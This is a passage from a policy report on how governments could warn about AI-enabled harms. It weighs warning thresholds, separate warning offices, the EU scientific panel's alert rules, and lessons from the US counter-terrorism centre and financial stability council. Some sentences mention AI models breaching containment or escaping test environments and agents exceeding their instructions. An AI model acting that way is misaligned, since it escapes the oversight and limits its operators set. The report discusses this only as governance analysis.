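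Whether to wait a month for more evidence depends on how much of the loss would still be avoidable by then. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the evidence would show a warning to be unnecessary, and a one in four chance that it would raise the probability of the loss to 8%. If only $2 billion of the loss were still avoidable after a month, precautions in the 8% case would save $160 million on average, or $60 million after costs. Averaged over both outcomes, waiting would be worth $15 million, compared with $100 million for warning at once. If the whole $10 billion were still avoidable, waiting would be worth $175 million and would be the better choice. The first case is closer to a pathogen that calls for a stockpile, and the second to a software flaw that defenders can patch in days.

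The division between fields in the three-agency example can also raise the threshold for warning, even when nobody fears embarrassment. If the $10 billion loss were spread evenly across ten fields, an agency that counted only its own $1 billion would not consider $100 million of precautions worthwhile until the chance of the loss reached 10%. Ten competent agencies could therefore all stay silent at 9%, even though their combined losses would justify a warning at 1%.

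The rule also means that no single percentage can serve for every decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a priority. Regular interviews with AI companies' employees cost so little that a much smaller chance would justify them. Halting the training of new models for a year would cost far more, so only a higher chance or a larger avoidable loss would justify it.

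Nobody has figures this precise for a new danger, but writing down rough ones helps people see what they disagree about. In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, for instance, critics who thought rival models could do as much damage were disputing the size of the avoidable loss.

### The argument for a separate warner

One way to avoid the political damage is to have someone else give the warning. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House before the attacks of September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, another former White House official, proposed this in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They studied experts who correctly predicted disasters but could not get the right people to act, as with the flooding of New Orleans and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Often, responsibility was spread so widely that each official could leave the matter to another. Clarke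 and Eddy recommended a small National Warning Office in the White House to look out for emerging disasters of many kinds.

The historical cases are seriously limited as evidence because the experts in them turned out to be right. We cannot tell from these cases how many equally confident experts were wrong. An office that took every confident expert seriously might order many unnecessary precautions.

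US intelligence agencies have some experience of separating warning from analysis. After the Korean War began in 1950, they set up a committee to watch for signs of attack, and it later acquired a permanent staff. In 1979 they created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a senior official who could challenge regional specialists' views. Clarke and Eddy recount that on 25 July 1990 Charles Allen, who then held the post, put the chance of an Iraqi attack on Kuwait at 60%. Several Arab leaders were assuring Washington that Saddam Hussein was bluffing, but Iraq invaded on 2 August.

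Allen's position probably made it easier for him to disagree with his colleagues, but it gave senior officials no new reason to listen to him. They did little in response to his warning of a 60% chance of war, even though that was well above any sensible threshold for inexpensive precautions.

The intelligence agencies abolished the senior post for warning in 2011 and left warning to the officers for each region or subject. That can work when a threat clearly falls within one officer's area. But the change left no senior officer responsible for looking across subjects for weaknesses, such as one that hospitals and banks share.

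The present arrangements create conflicts of interest. Under Rosen and Covino's plan, two of the offices that Jay Clayton now runs would help decide which signs justify a warning, and a warning could suggest that the policies of his own task force had failed. CAISI has less policy to defend, but its staff might hesitate to issue a warning if it could lead a developer to refuse them permission to test its next model.

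### What a separate warner loses

Wasil and colleagues recommend that a single emergency unit both analyse and warn. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers when an emergency occurs, so the people who give the warning would be able to explain it.

Suppose, by contrast, that the analysts send a separate warning office a one-page summary of their finding that an AI model can take over an old type of pump controller. The office warns a water agency, whose engineers want to know which versions are affected, whether the attacker needs a password, and whether unplugging the remote connection is enough. The office has to ask the analysts and call back. After a few such calls, the engineers will either go straight to the analysts or stop taking the office seriously.

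Distance also makes it harder to interpret a sign. Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst for more than two decades, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* that good warning depends on exhaustive research, not just the latest reports. A warner who has not read the test records may be unable to tell whether an agent is looking for a way to escape or following a badly written instruction.

Another difficulty is that a body that repeatedly warns of unlikely harms will usually appear to be wrong, even if it judges the risks correctly. If it gives ten separate warnings, each about an event with a 2% chance of happening, there is an 82% chance that none of the events will happen. Its audience may then stop reading its warnings.

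An office that only warns may also warn too often, because critics will blame it for a disaster it missed, while other departments pay for the precautions. If it counted the blame for a missed attack as another $10 billion of loss, it would warn whenever the chance of an attack was above 0.5%, which is half the proper threshold. At a 0.7% chance, it would call for precautions that cost $100 million and save $70 million on average.

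Giving a probability with each warning would help the body keep people's trust when the event doesn't happen. Few people stop trusting a weather forecaster because it stayed dry after she gave a 20% chance of rain. But it would take hundreds of warnings to check whether events the body rated at 2% happen about 2% of the time. The body could build a record faster by also forecasting smaller things, such as whether the next model will pass the help-desk threshold.

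Recipients can also match the response to the probability. If $10 billion of loss is avoidable, a 2% chance of that loss justifies a measure that costs up to $200 million, while a $1 billion measure is justified only once the chance reaches 10%. Ten warnings that aren't followed by harm will annoy people less if the early measures are cheap.

### Panels of outside experts

Independent panels are another way to separate the people who warn from those who make policy. Three such panels assess AI for groups of governments, but only the European Union's has a formal power to issue warnings.

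| | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The European Commission | Britain chose the chair; more than 30 countries and international bodies supply advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| What it can see | Published work, plus company documents that the AI Office agrees to request | Mainly published research | Existing research |
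| Whom it can warn | The AI Office | Governments and the public | The General Assembly, other governments' forums and the public |
| Who must answer | The AI Office, within two weeks of a complete alert | Nobody | Nobody |
| Formal alerts | None announced by 25 November 2026 | No such power | No such power |

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, reviews the evidence without recommending policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Because a yearly report can miss a fast-moving danger, the team published two shorter updates in late 2025, before the second edition appeared in February 2026. These updates are the closest the report comes to a warning, but governments don't have to explain themselves if they ignore them.

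The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The panel writes an annual summary of research on the non-military uses of AI, and its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. This timetable suits slow changes, such as AI's effect on employment, but it is far too slow to warn about a model that can break into water utilities next month.

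The European panel is better placed to give an urgent warning. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June. They include Bengio and Stix, and the Commission reports that most work at universities. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and may not work for an AI provider during that time.

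The panel can issue a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Office can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or ask the company to take measures (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk, which brings stricter safety duties. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues point out that wealthy companies could delay those duties by contesting the classification (*A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, 2024).

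Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. A request for company information needs only 20 supporters, but the AI Office may refuse it. If the Office agrees, only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors, normally two, may read what the company sends. The other 28 members needed for a majority may therefore have to vote without seeing the strongest evidence. Members are paid only for work that the Office has requested, so they receive no fee for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

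The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about an alert from the panel. If it asks for more information, the two weeks run from the date it receives the answer. If it decides against taking any measures, it closes the alert. The European Commission's regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, though it does require reasons when the Office refuses a request for information. The Office must also inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it acts on an alert, but not when it decides to do nothing. National governments might therefore never learn of an alert that the Office closed.

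The panel was also late to start. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August, until it gained its full powers to investigate AI companies. The Commission appointed the panel ten months into that year.

No alert appears in the Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation does not require its secretariat to publish alerts. The Commission does describe less formal help from the panel. On 9 October, twelve weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, the panel held a special meeting about loss of control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked both companies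 about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since.

An alert would have added little by then, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents and had been using its new powers for weeks. It sent its first formal requests to AI companies on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A formal alert matters more when the Office has missed something or would rather not act.

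The law may also leave some dangers uncovered. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents have raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. An alert must also concern a particular model and include a contact at its provider. The panel could issue an alert about one model that deceives help desks, but it could not use the alert procedure to warn hospitals that any of a dozen models could do the same.

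### What has to stay connected

The analysts themselves should estimate how likely a harm is, because the estimate depends on details that a summary leaves out. Someone else can decide whether to send a warning, and can also choose the response, since a testing laboratory should not decide whether to close a port or restrict exports.

If the jobs are separate, the estimate has to reach the recipient unchanged. The head of a warning office could add her own view that the danger is lower, but she should not be able to replace 2% with "unlikely". Agreeing on the threshold beforehand would also reduce the political damage from a false alarm, because she could point to the rule instead of defending a personal judgement. In the example, that could keep her from staying silent when the estimate is between 1% and 5%.

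She also needs the right to see the evidence and question the analysts. The analysts need a way to reach a decision-maker if she refuses to pass on a result above the threshold. Otherwise a separate office only adds another person who can stop a warning.

The recipient of a warning should have to reply by a set date and give reasons, even for doing nothing. Allen could not demand such a reply in 1990, and the European panel has only a partial right to one. A written refusal would give an auditor or legislature something to examine afterwards, though it would not force anyone to act.

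Even if a senior official replies promptly, someone still has to warn the hospital. Nobody in Washington has that job, and the European alert procedure ends at the AI Office. A warning office could send the message through the sector agencies, which have the telephone numbers, but an analyst who understands the test would have to be available that day to answer the hospital's questions.

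## How designated bodies have worked in counter-terrorism and finance

The United States has twice responded to a disaster by making one body responsible for risks that several agencies had each seen in part. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center, which Hersman offers as a model for her fusion centre. After the financial crisis of 2008, it created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and a research office to support it. Each body has since had a serious failure, and the official reviews of those failures offer some evidence on whether naming a responsible body closes a gap between agencies.

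### The centre and the Christmas Day bomber

US agencies had useful information about the September 2001 hijackers but did not combine it. The CIA knew in early 2000, for example, that one of them had a US visa, but did not have him put on a watchlist until August 2001. A 2004 law therefore made the National Counterterrorism Center the "primary organization" for analysing and integrating the government's intelligence on terrorism, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010). In additional views, committee members Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr wrote that no other intelligence agency had access to every intelligence database as well as law enforcement information. The centre had much of what supporters of a designated body for AI ask for, namely a legal duty and broad access to data.

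On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner descending towards Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. His father had already spoken to US officials in Nigeria, and the embassy had recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Staff at the CIA and in the centre's watchlisting office thought the evidence justified only an entry in a general database of terrorist identities, which did not stop him from boarding. The watchlisting office did not search for more evidence because it normally just processed whatever it received.

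Other databases held more reports about him, some of which identified him only in part. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure, including five that concerned only the CIA and two that concerned only the centre. The CIA did not distribute one key report until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant files because of a mistake in her computer profile. But the committee also concluded that the centre was responsible for connecting the reports and was able to do so.

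Although the law named a primary organisation, the committee found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat. The centre told the committee that "no one entity" in the intelligence agencies had sole responsibility. According to Chambliss and Burr, the centre's daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office there examined the rest. This left a gap between the centre's offices similar to the gap between agencies that Congress had tried to close.

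In *Fire Down Below*, Civins (2011) blamed ambiguity in the legislation. A stricter word than "primary" would have made it harder for the centre to spread the blame, but analysts would still have been short of time. Several said they struggled to search a large volume of material on top of their daily work. The centre's systems could not follow every lead automatically, so analysts had to search several databases and remember what they had read.

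Officials disagreed about whether better sharing would have helped. ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010) reports that the former chairs of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks, told senators that analysis had failed, not information sharing. When the Director of National Intelligence made a similar claim, Chambliss and Burr replied that some of the errors were the same as those before 2001. The list of failures partly supports both sides, because the FBI analyst lacked access while the centre's analysts had it. For AI, a safe harbour and a secure channel could bring more reports to a central body, but would not give its staff time to follow them up.

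Chambliss and Burr also argued that several agencies should analyse the same threats, so that one could catch what another missed, as long as one of them was ultimately responsible. If two teams each miss a third of plots and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one plot in nine. In 2009, however, analysts at the centre, the CIA and the NSA were all concentrating on attacks inside Yemen, so they tended to miss the same thing. Two bodies that ran the same tests on AI models would have a similar problem.

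The failure looks simpler in hindsight than it was. Officials told the committee that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands, and that other threats had seemed more urgent. Judging the analysts fairly would require knowing how many harmless people had equally suspicious files.

### The centre since 2009

The Daily Herald reported that ODNI, which oversees the centre, responded by staffing a team there to pursue threat leads "thoroughly and exhaustively" and identify what other agencies should do about them. This directly addressed the earlier failure to examine lesser threats. ODNI also warned that institutional and technological barriers still hindered information sharing.

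Recent public evidence concerns the centre's leadership and priorities more than its performance. Its director, Joe Kent, resigned in March 2026 over the war with Iran, saying that Iran had posed no imminent threat, according to CBS News' *Trump aide Sebastian Gorka signals he's interested in top counterterrorism post*. Joe Weirsky then became acting director. Legis1's *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing* (2026) reports that the Senate committee scheduled a hearing on his nomination for 18 November, about eight months after Kent left.

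Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026) described the centre in May as "still reeling from a year of upheavals". The publication also reported a shift towards drug trafficking and Latin America, largely at the expense of counter-terrorism. A president can reasonably change priorities. The centre still has its legal mandate, but that does not guarantee it a settled director or the attention of the White House.

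The centre's parent, ODNI, has also been unsettled, with at least three people running it in 2026. When Bill Pulte became its acting head in June, O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, suggested in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that the office might be taking on a more political function. This was an opinion about one appointment, and Jay Clayton has since replaced Pulte. A new AI centre at ODNI would compete for Clayton's time with the White House task force and cyber office that he also runs.

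### A council of financial regulators

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council the job of identifying risks to the financial system as a whole and responding to emerging threats. The treasury secretary chairs the council, which has 15 members. The ten who can vote include the heads of the main federal financial regulators. The same law created the Office of Financial Research, which supplies the council with data and analysis and can demand data from financial companies, by subpoena if necessary.

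The council has stronger powers than the counterterrorism centre but has rarely used them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the council's record up to June 2023 in *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023).

| Power | Who must respond | Use by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Put a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision | The company | Four companies in 2013–14, all released by October 2018 |
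| Place an operator of payment or clearing systems under stricter rules | The operator | Eight operators, all in 2012 |
| Place a payment, clearing or settlement activity under stricter rules | Financial institutions that carry it out | Never |
| Formally recommend tighter standards to a regulator | The regulator, which must adopt them or explain in writing why not | One proposal, in 2012 |
| Give advice in the annual report | Nobody | Every year |

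The council's power over activities is the closest to what a body for cross-cutting vulnerabilities would need, because it covers a practice that many institutions share. The council has never used it. GAO warned in 2016 that the council's powers might not cover broad risks that do not start in a particular company. In 2023, it repeated that Congress should consider matching the council's powers to its mission.

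Binding powers also expose a body to lawsuits. The insurer MetLife challenged its designation, and in 2016 a federal court overturned it, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost the company. An AI body that could order a shared repair would need good estimates of both costs and benefits to defend its orders in court.

The council therefore relies on advice, much of which is vague. GAO examined 164 recommendations in six areas of risk from the council's annual reports for 2015 to 2022. It found that 55% did not specify who should act, and only 7% gave a date. Nearly half of the recommended actions were to assess, monitor, coordinate, consider or do something similar. The council's staff replied that regulators help to draft the advice, so they know which parts apply to them and may already be working on them. That may be true, but outsiders would still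 find it hard to check whether anyone had followed the advice.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has sometimes helped agencies analyse risks together. No single regulator could see all the risks of hedge funds, so in 2021 the council revived a working group to study them. The group found that hedge funds were among the three largest types of seller when the market for US government bonds seized up in March 2020. It then built a system for several agencies to monitor the funds together, according to the council's *Annual Report* (2022).

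LIBOR was an even clearer cross-cutting vulnerability. This benchmark interest rate set the payments on a huge number of contracts but depended on figures from a small panel of banks. The council had warned about it since 2013, and its 2022 report urged firms to move their remaining contracts to another rate before 30 June 2023, when the last dollar LIBOR rates would end. Firms could act on this advice because it included a deadline and a substitute. The council deserves only part of the credit, since regulators in other countries also wanted to replace LIBOR.

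### Warnings before the bank failures of 2023

Three US banks failed between March and May 2023, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates nine times in a year, by a total of 4.75 percentage points. A bond that pays a fixed 2% loses value when new bonds pay 5%. With ten years left to run, it would sell for about 77% of its face value. A bank with $90 million in deposits and $100 million in assets, half of them in such bonds, has $10 million of capital. It would lose about $11.6 million, more than all of that capital, if it sold the bonds. It can avoid taking the loss until withdrawals force it to sell. Depositors with more than the insured limit have the most to lose by waiting, so a rumour can make them all withdraw at once.

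Silicon Valley Bank, the first of the three to fail, had both weaknesses. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the Federal Reserve later cited it as an example of how a bank with many uninsured deposits can run short of cash when its securities fall steeply in value.

The council had noticed the first weakness. In its 2021 report it advised regulators to make sure that institutions were attentive to rising interest rates. GAO found that the council's committees and members discussed the subject at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023. In its December 2022 report, the council told banks and their supervisors to assess whether the banks had enough capital, taking unrealised losses on securities into account. But the report's executive summary did not mention uninsured deposits, and banks were not among the council's four priorities for the year, which were non-bank financial firms,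 the government bond market, climate change and digital assets.

The Office of Financial Research was more reassuring in January 2023, two months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. It found that threats to financial stability had risen, and it counted higher interest rates among the challenges for financial institutions (Office of Financial Research, *OFR Finds Elevated Threats to U.S. Financial Stability*, 2023). But it also described banks as well capitalised, with capital ratios well above the legal minimum (regreport.info, *Systemic risk to financial system rose in 2022 in wake of inflation*, 2023). The rules let many banks leave paper losses out of those ratios, so the ratios could look healthy even when the losses were large. The office added that no insured bank had failed since October 2020, and that this and the low number of troubled banks "illustrate the current health of the banking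 sector" (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

The bank regulators sat on the council, had heard about the danger repeatedly and already had authority over the banks, so this was not mainly a failure to share information between agencies. In its early findings, GAO blamed two of the failures on risky business strategies and weak management of cash and risk. Other banks may have reduced their exposure because of the council's advice, but nobody has measured that.

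The emergency response also relied largely on another law. On the recommendation of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the treasury secretary allowed the government to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). The Dodd Frank Update reports that the council afterwards recommended closer monitoring of uninsured deposits.

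### What the council has said about AI

The council was already discussing AI before the bank failures. Its 2022 report had a section on the use of AI in financial services and described the industry's dependence on a few outside suppliers as a possible risk. By the 2025 report, AI was one of four priorities, along with cyber security, the government bond market and modernising regulation. Of these, only the bond market had also been a priority in 2022.

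In February 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House that relying heavily on a few AI vendors could make a cyber attack or technical failure more damaging, according to IANS's *AI emerges as new financial stability test for US*. He did not consider the difficulty of explaining AI decisions a priority for financial stability. He told senators that the council should encourage companies to reduce risks before it recommends more regulation, according to IANS's *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system*.

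Officials have also warned that caution about AI carries risks. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC, Treasury Department launch effort to support financial sector AI adoption* (2026) quotes Bessent calling a failure to adopt useful technology "its own risk". The Treasury Department's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) reports that Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council, argued in May that reluctance to innovate could threaten stability.

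They have a point, because a bank with poor fraud detection is an easier target. But faster adoption could increase the reliance on a few vendors that worries Bessent. A chair responsible for promoting AI in finance might hesitate to publish an assessment that banks were adopting it too fast. Members of the council can still give their own views in public. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr's November speech on AI and financial stability was his fourth on AI in a year (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*).

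The council has an AI working group, and in September it discussed its members' efforts against fraud. It also approved a budget of $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). That is slightly less than CAISI's regular allocation, but the council can also draw on staff from its member agencies. It could study voice cloning as a threat to banks, and the law lets it consider risks that originate outside finance, but it would have much less reason to study the threat voice cloning poses to hospitals.

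### The two bodies compared

| | National Counterterrorism Center | Financial Stability Oversight Council and Office of Financial Research |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Analyse and integrate the government's intelligence on terrorism | Identify risks to financial stability and respond to emerging threats |
| Compulsory access to data | Broad access to government databases | The research office can subpoena financial companies |
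| Power to make others act | Mostly information and recommendations | Binding rules for designated companies and operators; otherwise mostly advice |
| Independence | Part of ODNI; the president nominates its director | The treasury secretary chairs the council; most voting members run agencies that it advises |
| Durability | In law since 2004, but with changing leaders and priorities | In law since 2010, but with changing priorities and rules for using its powers |

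Both bodies have survived several changes of president, though new governments can change the bodies' work. In 2019 the council made it harder to designate companies by requiring an analysis of costs and benefits and an estimate of how likely the company was to get into trouble. In 2023 it proposed to drop both requirements. By July 2026 it was working on another version, according to the Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026).

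Nobody can say how either field would have fared without its designated body. Congress created a single national counter-terrorism centre while the government was also tightening airport security and visa checks, and the Dodd-Frank Act created the council along with stricter rules for banks. A plot that analysts stop early may also remain secret, whereas a failure leads to a public inquiry.

Long quiet periods are weak evidence too. Suppose that without the centre, major attacks would happen at random about once every ten years. The chance of a decade without one would be 37%. If the centre halved the rate of attacks, that chance would rise to 61%. A quiet decade would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely with an effective centre as with a useless one. Someone who initially thought the centre was equally likely to be effective or useless should be about 62% confident that it works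 after a quiet decade. The Office of Financial Research relied on similarly weak evidence when it cited two years without a bank failure as a sign of health.

Regular reviews could at least show whether agencies follow a body's advice. By 2023, the council had carried out only three internal reviews, and none covered all its work. GAO recommended a regular review process, and the Treasury partly agreed.

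### What an AI body could copy

The most useful lesson from 2009 is that a central body can miss risks that no agency ranks first. The counterterrorism centre's daily report left out lesser threats. In the three-agency example, each agency ranked the shared weakness second, so a central body that asked each agency only for its greatest worry would miss it too. A law could require the body to compare the agencies' full lists and make a named official responsible for each weakness that appears on several of them.

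A technical institute and a warning office both need a rule that obliges recipients to reply to their recommendations, and the council's rule for formal recommendations would provide one. The council has rarely used its power to make such recommendations, so Congress might have to require an AI body to make them, for example whenever the estimated loss from a shared weakness exceeds a set amount.

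Matching records would be harder for AI-enabled harm than for terrorism. Counter-terrorism analysts can often search for a person's name, though the search can fail if the spelling differs or the identification is partial, and they can study known groups and their methods. The person who commits an AI-enabled fraud may be unknown to every agency, and when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, there may be no person directing the harm. Reports about a shared weakness also have no name to match, and the organisations that write them still lack common terms.

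Banks report much of their business in a standard format, so an analyst can add up the paper losses of hundreds of them. Analysts can also test a warning sign against a long history of bank failures. The known AI incidents of 2026 are too few for such a test, and their number depends partly on how hard companies looked for them.

The council also has the advantage that its members already supervise most of the institutions it is concerned about. Some of the organisations exposed to AI-enabled harm, such as small laboratory suppliers, may have no regulator that checks how they verify a customer's identity. Congress could give an AI body the research office's power to demand data, but Congress would have to decide which hospitals, utilities, suppliers and developers must comply. These organisations would also need to record the same weakness in the same way before the body could combine their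 data.
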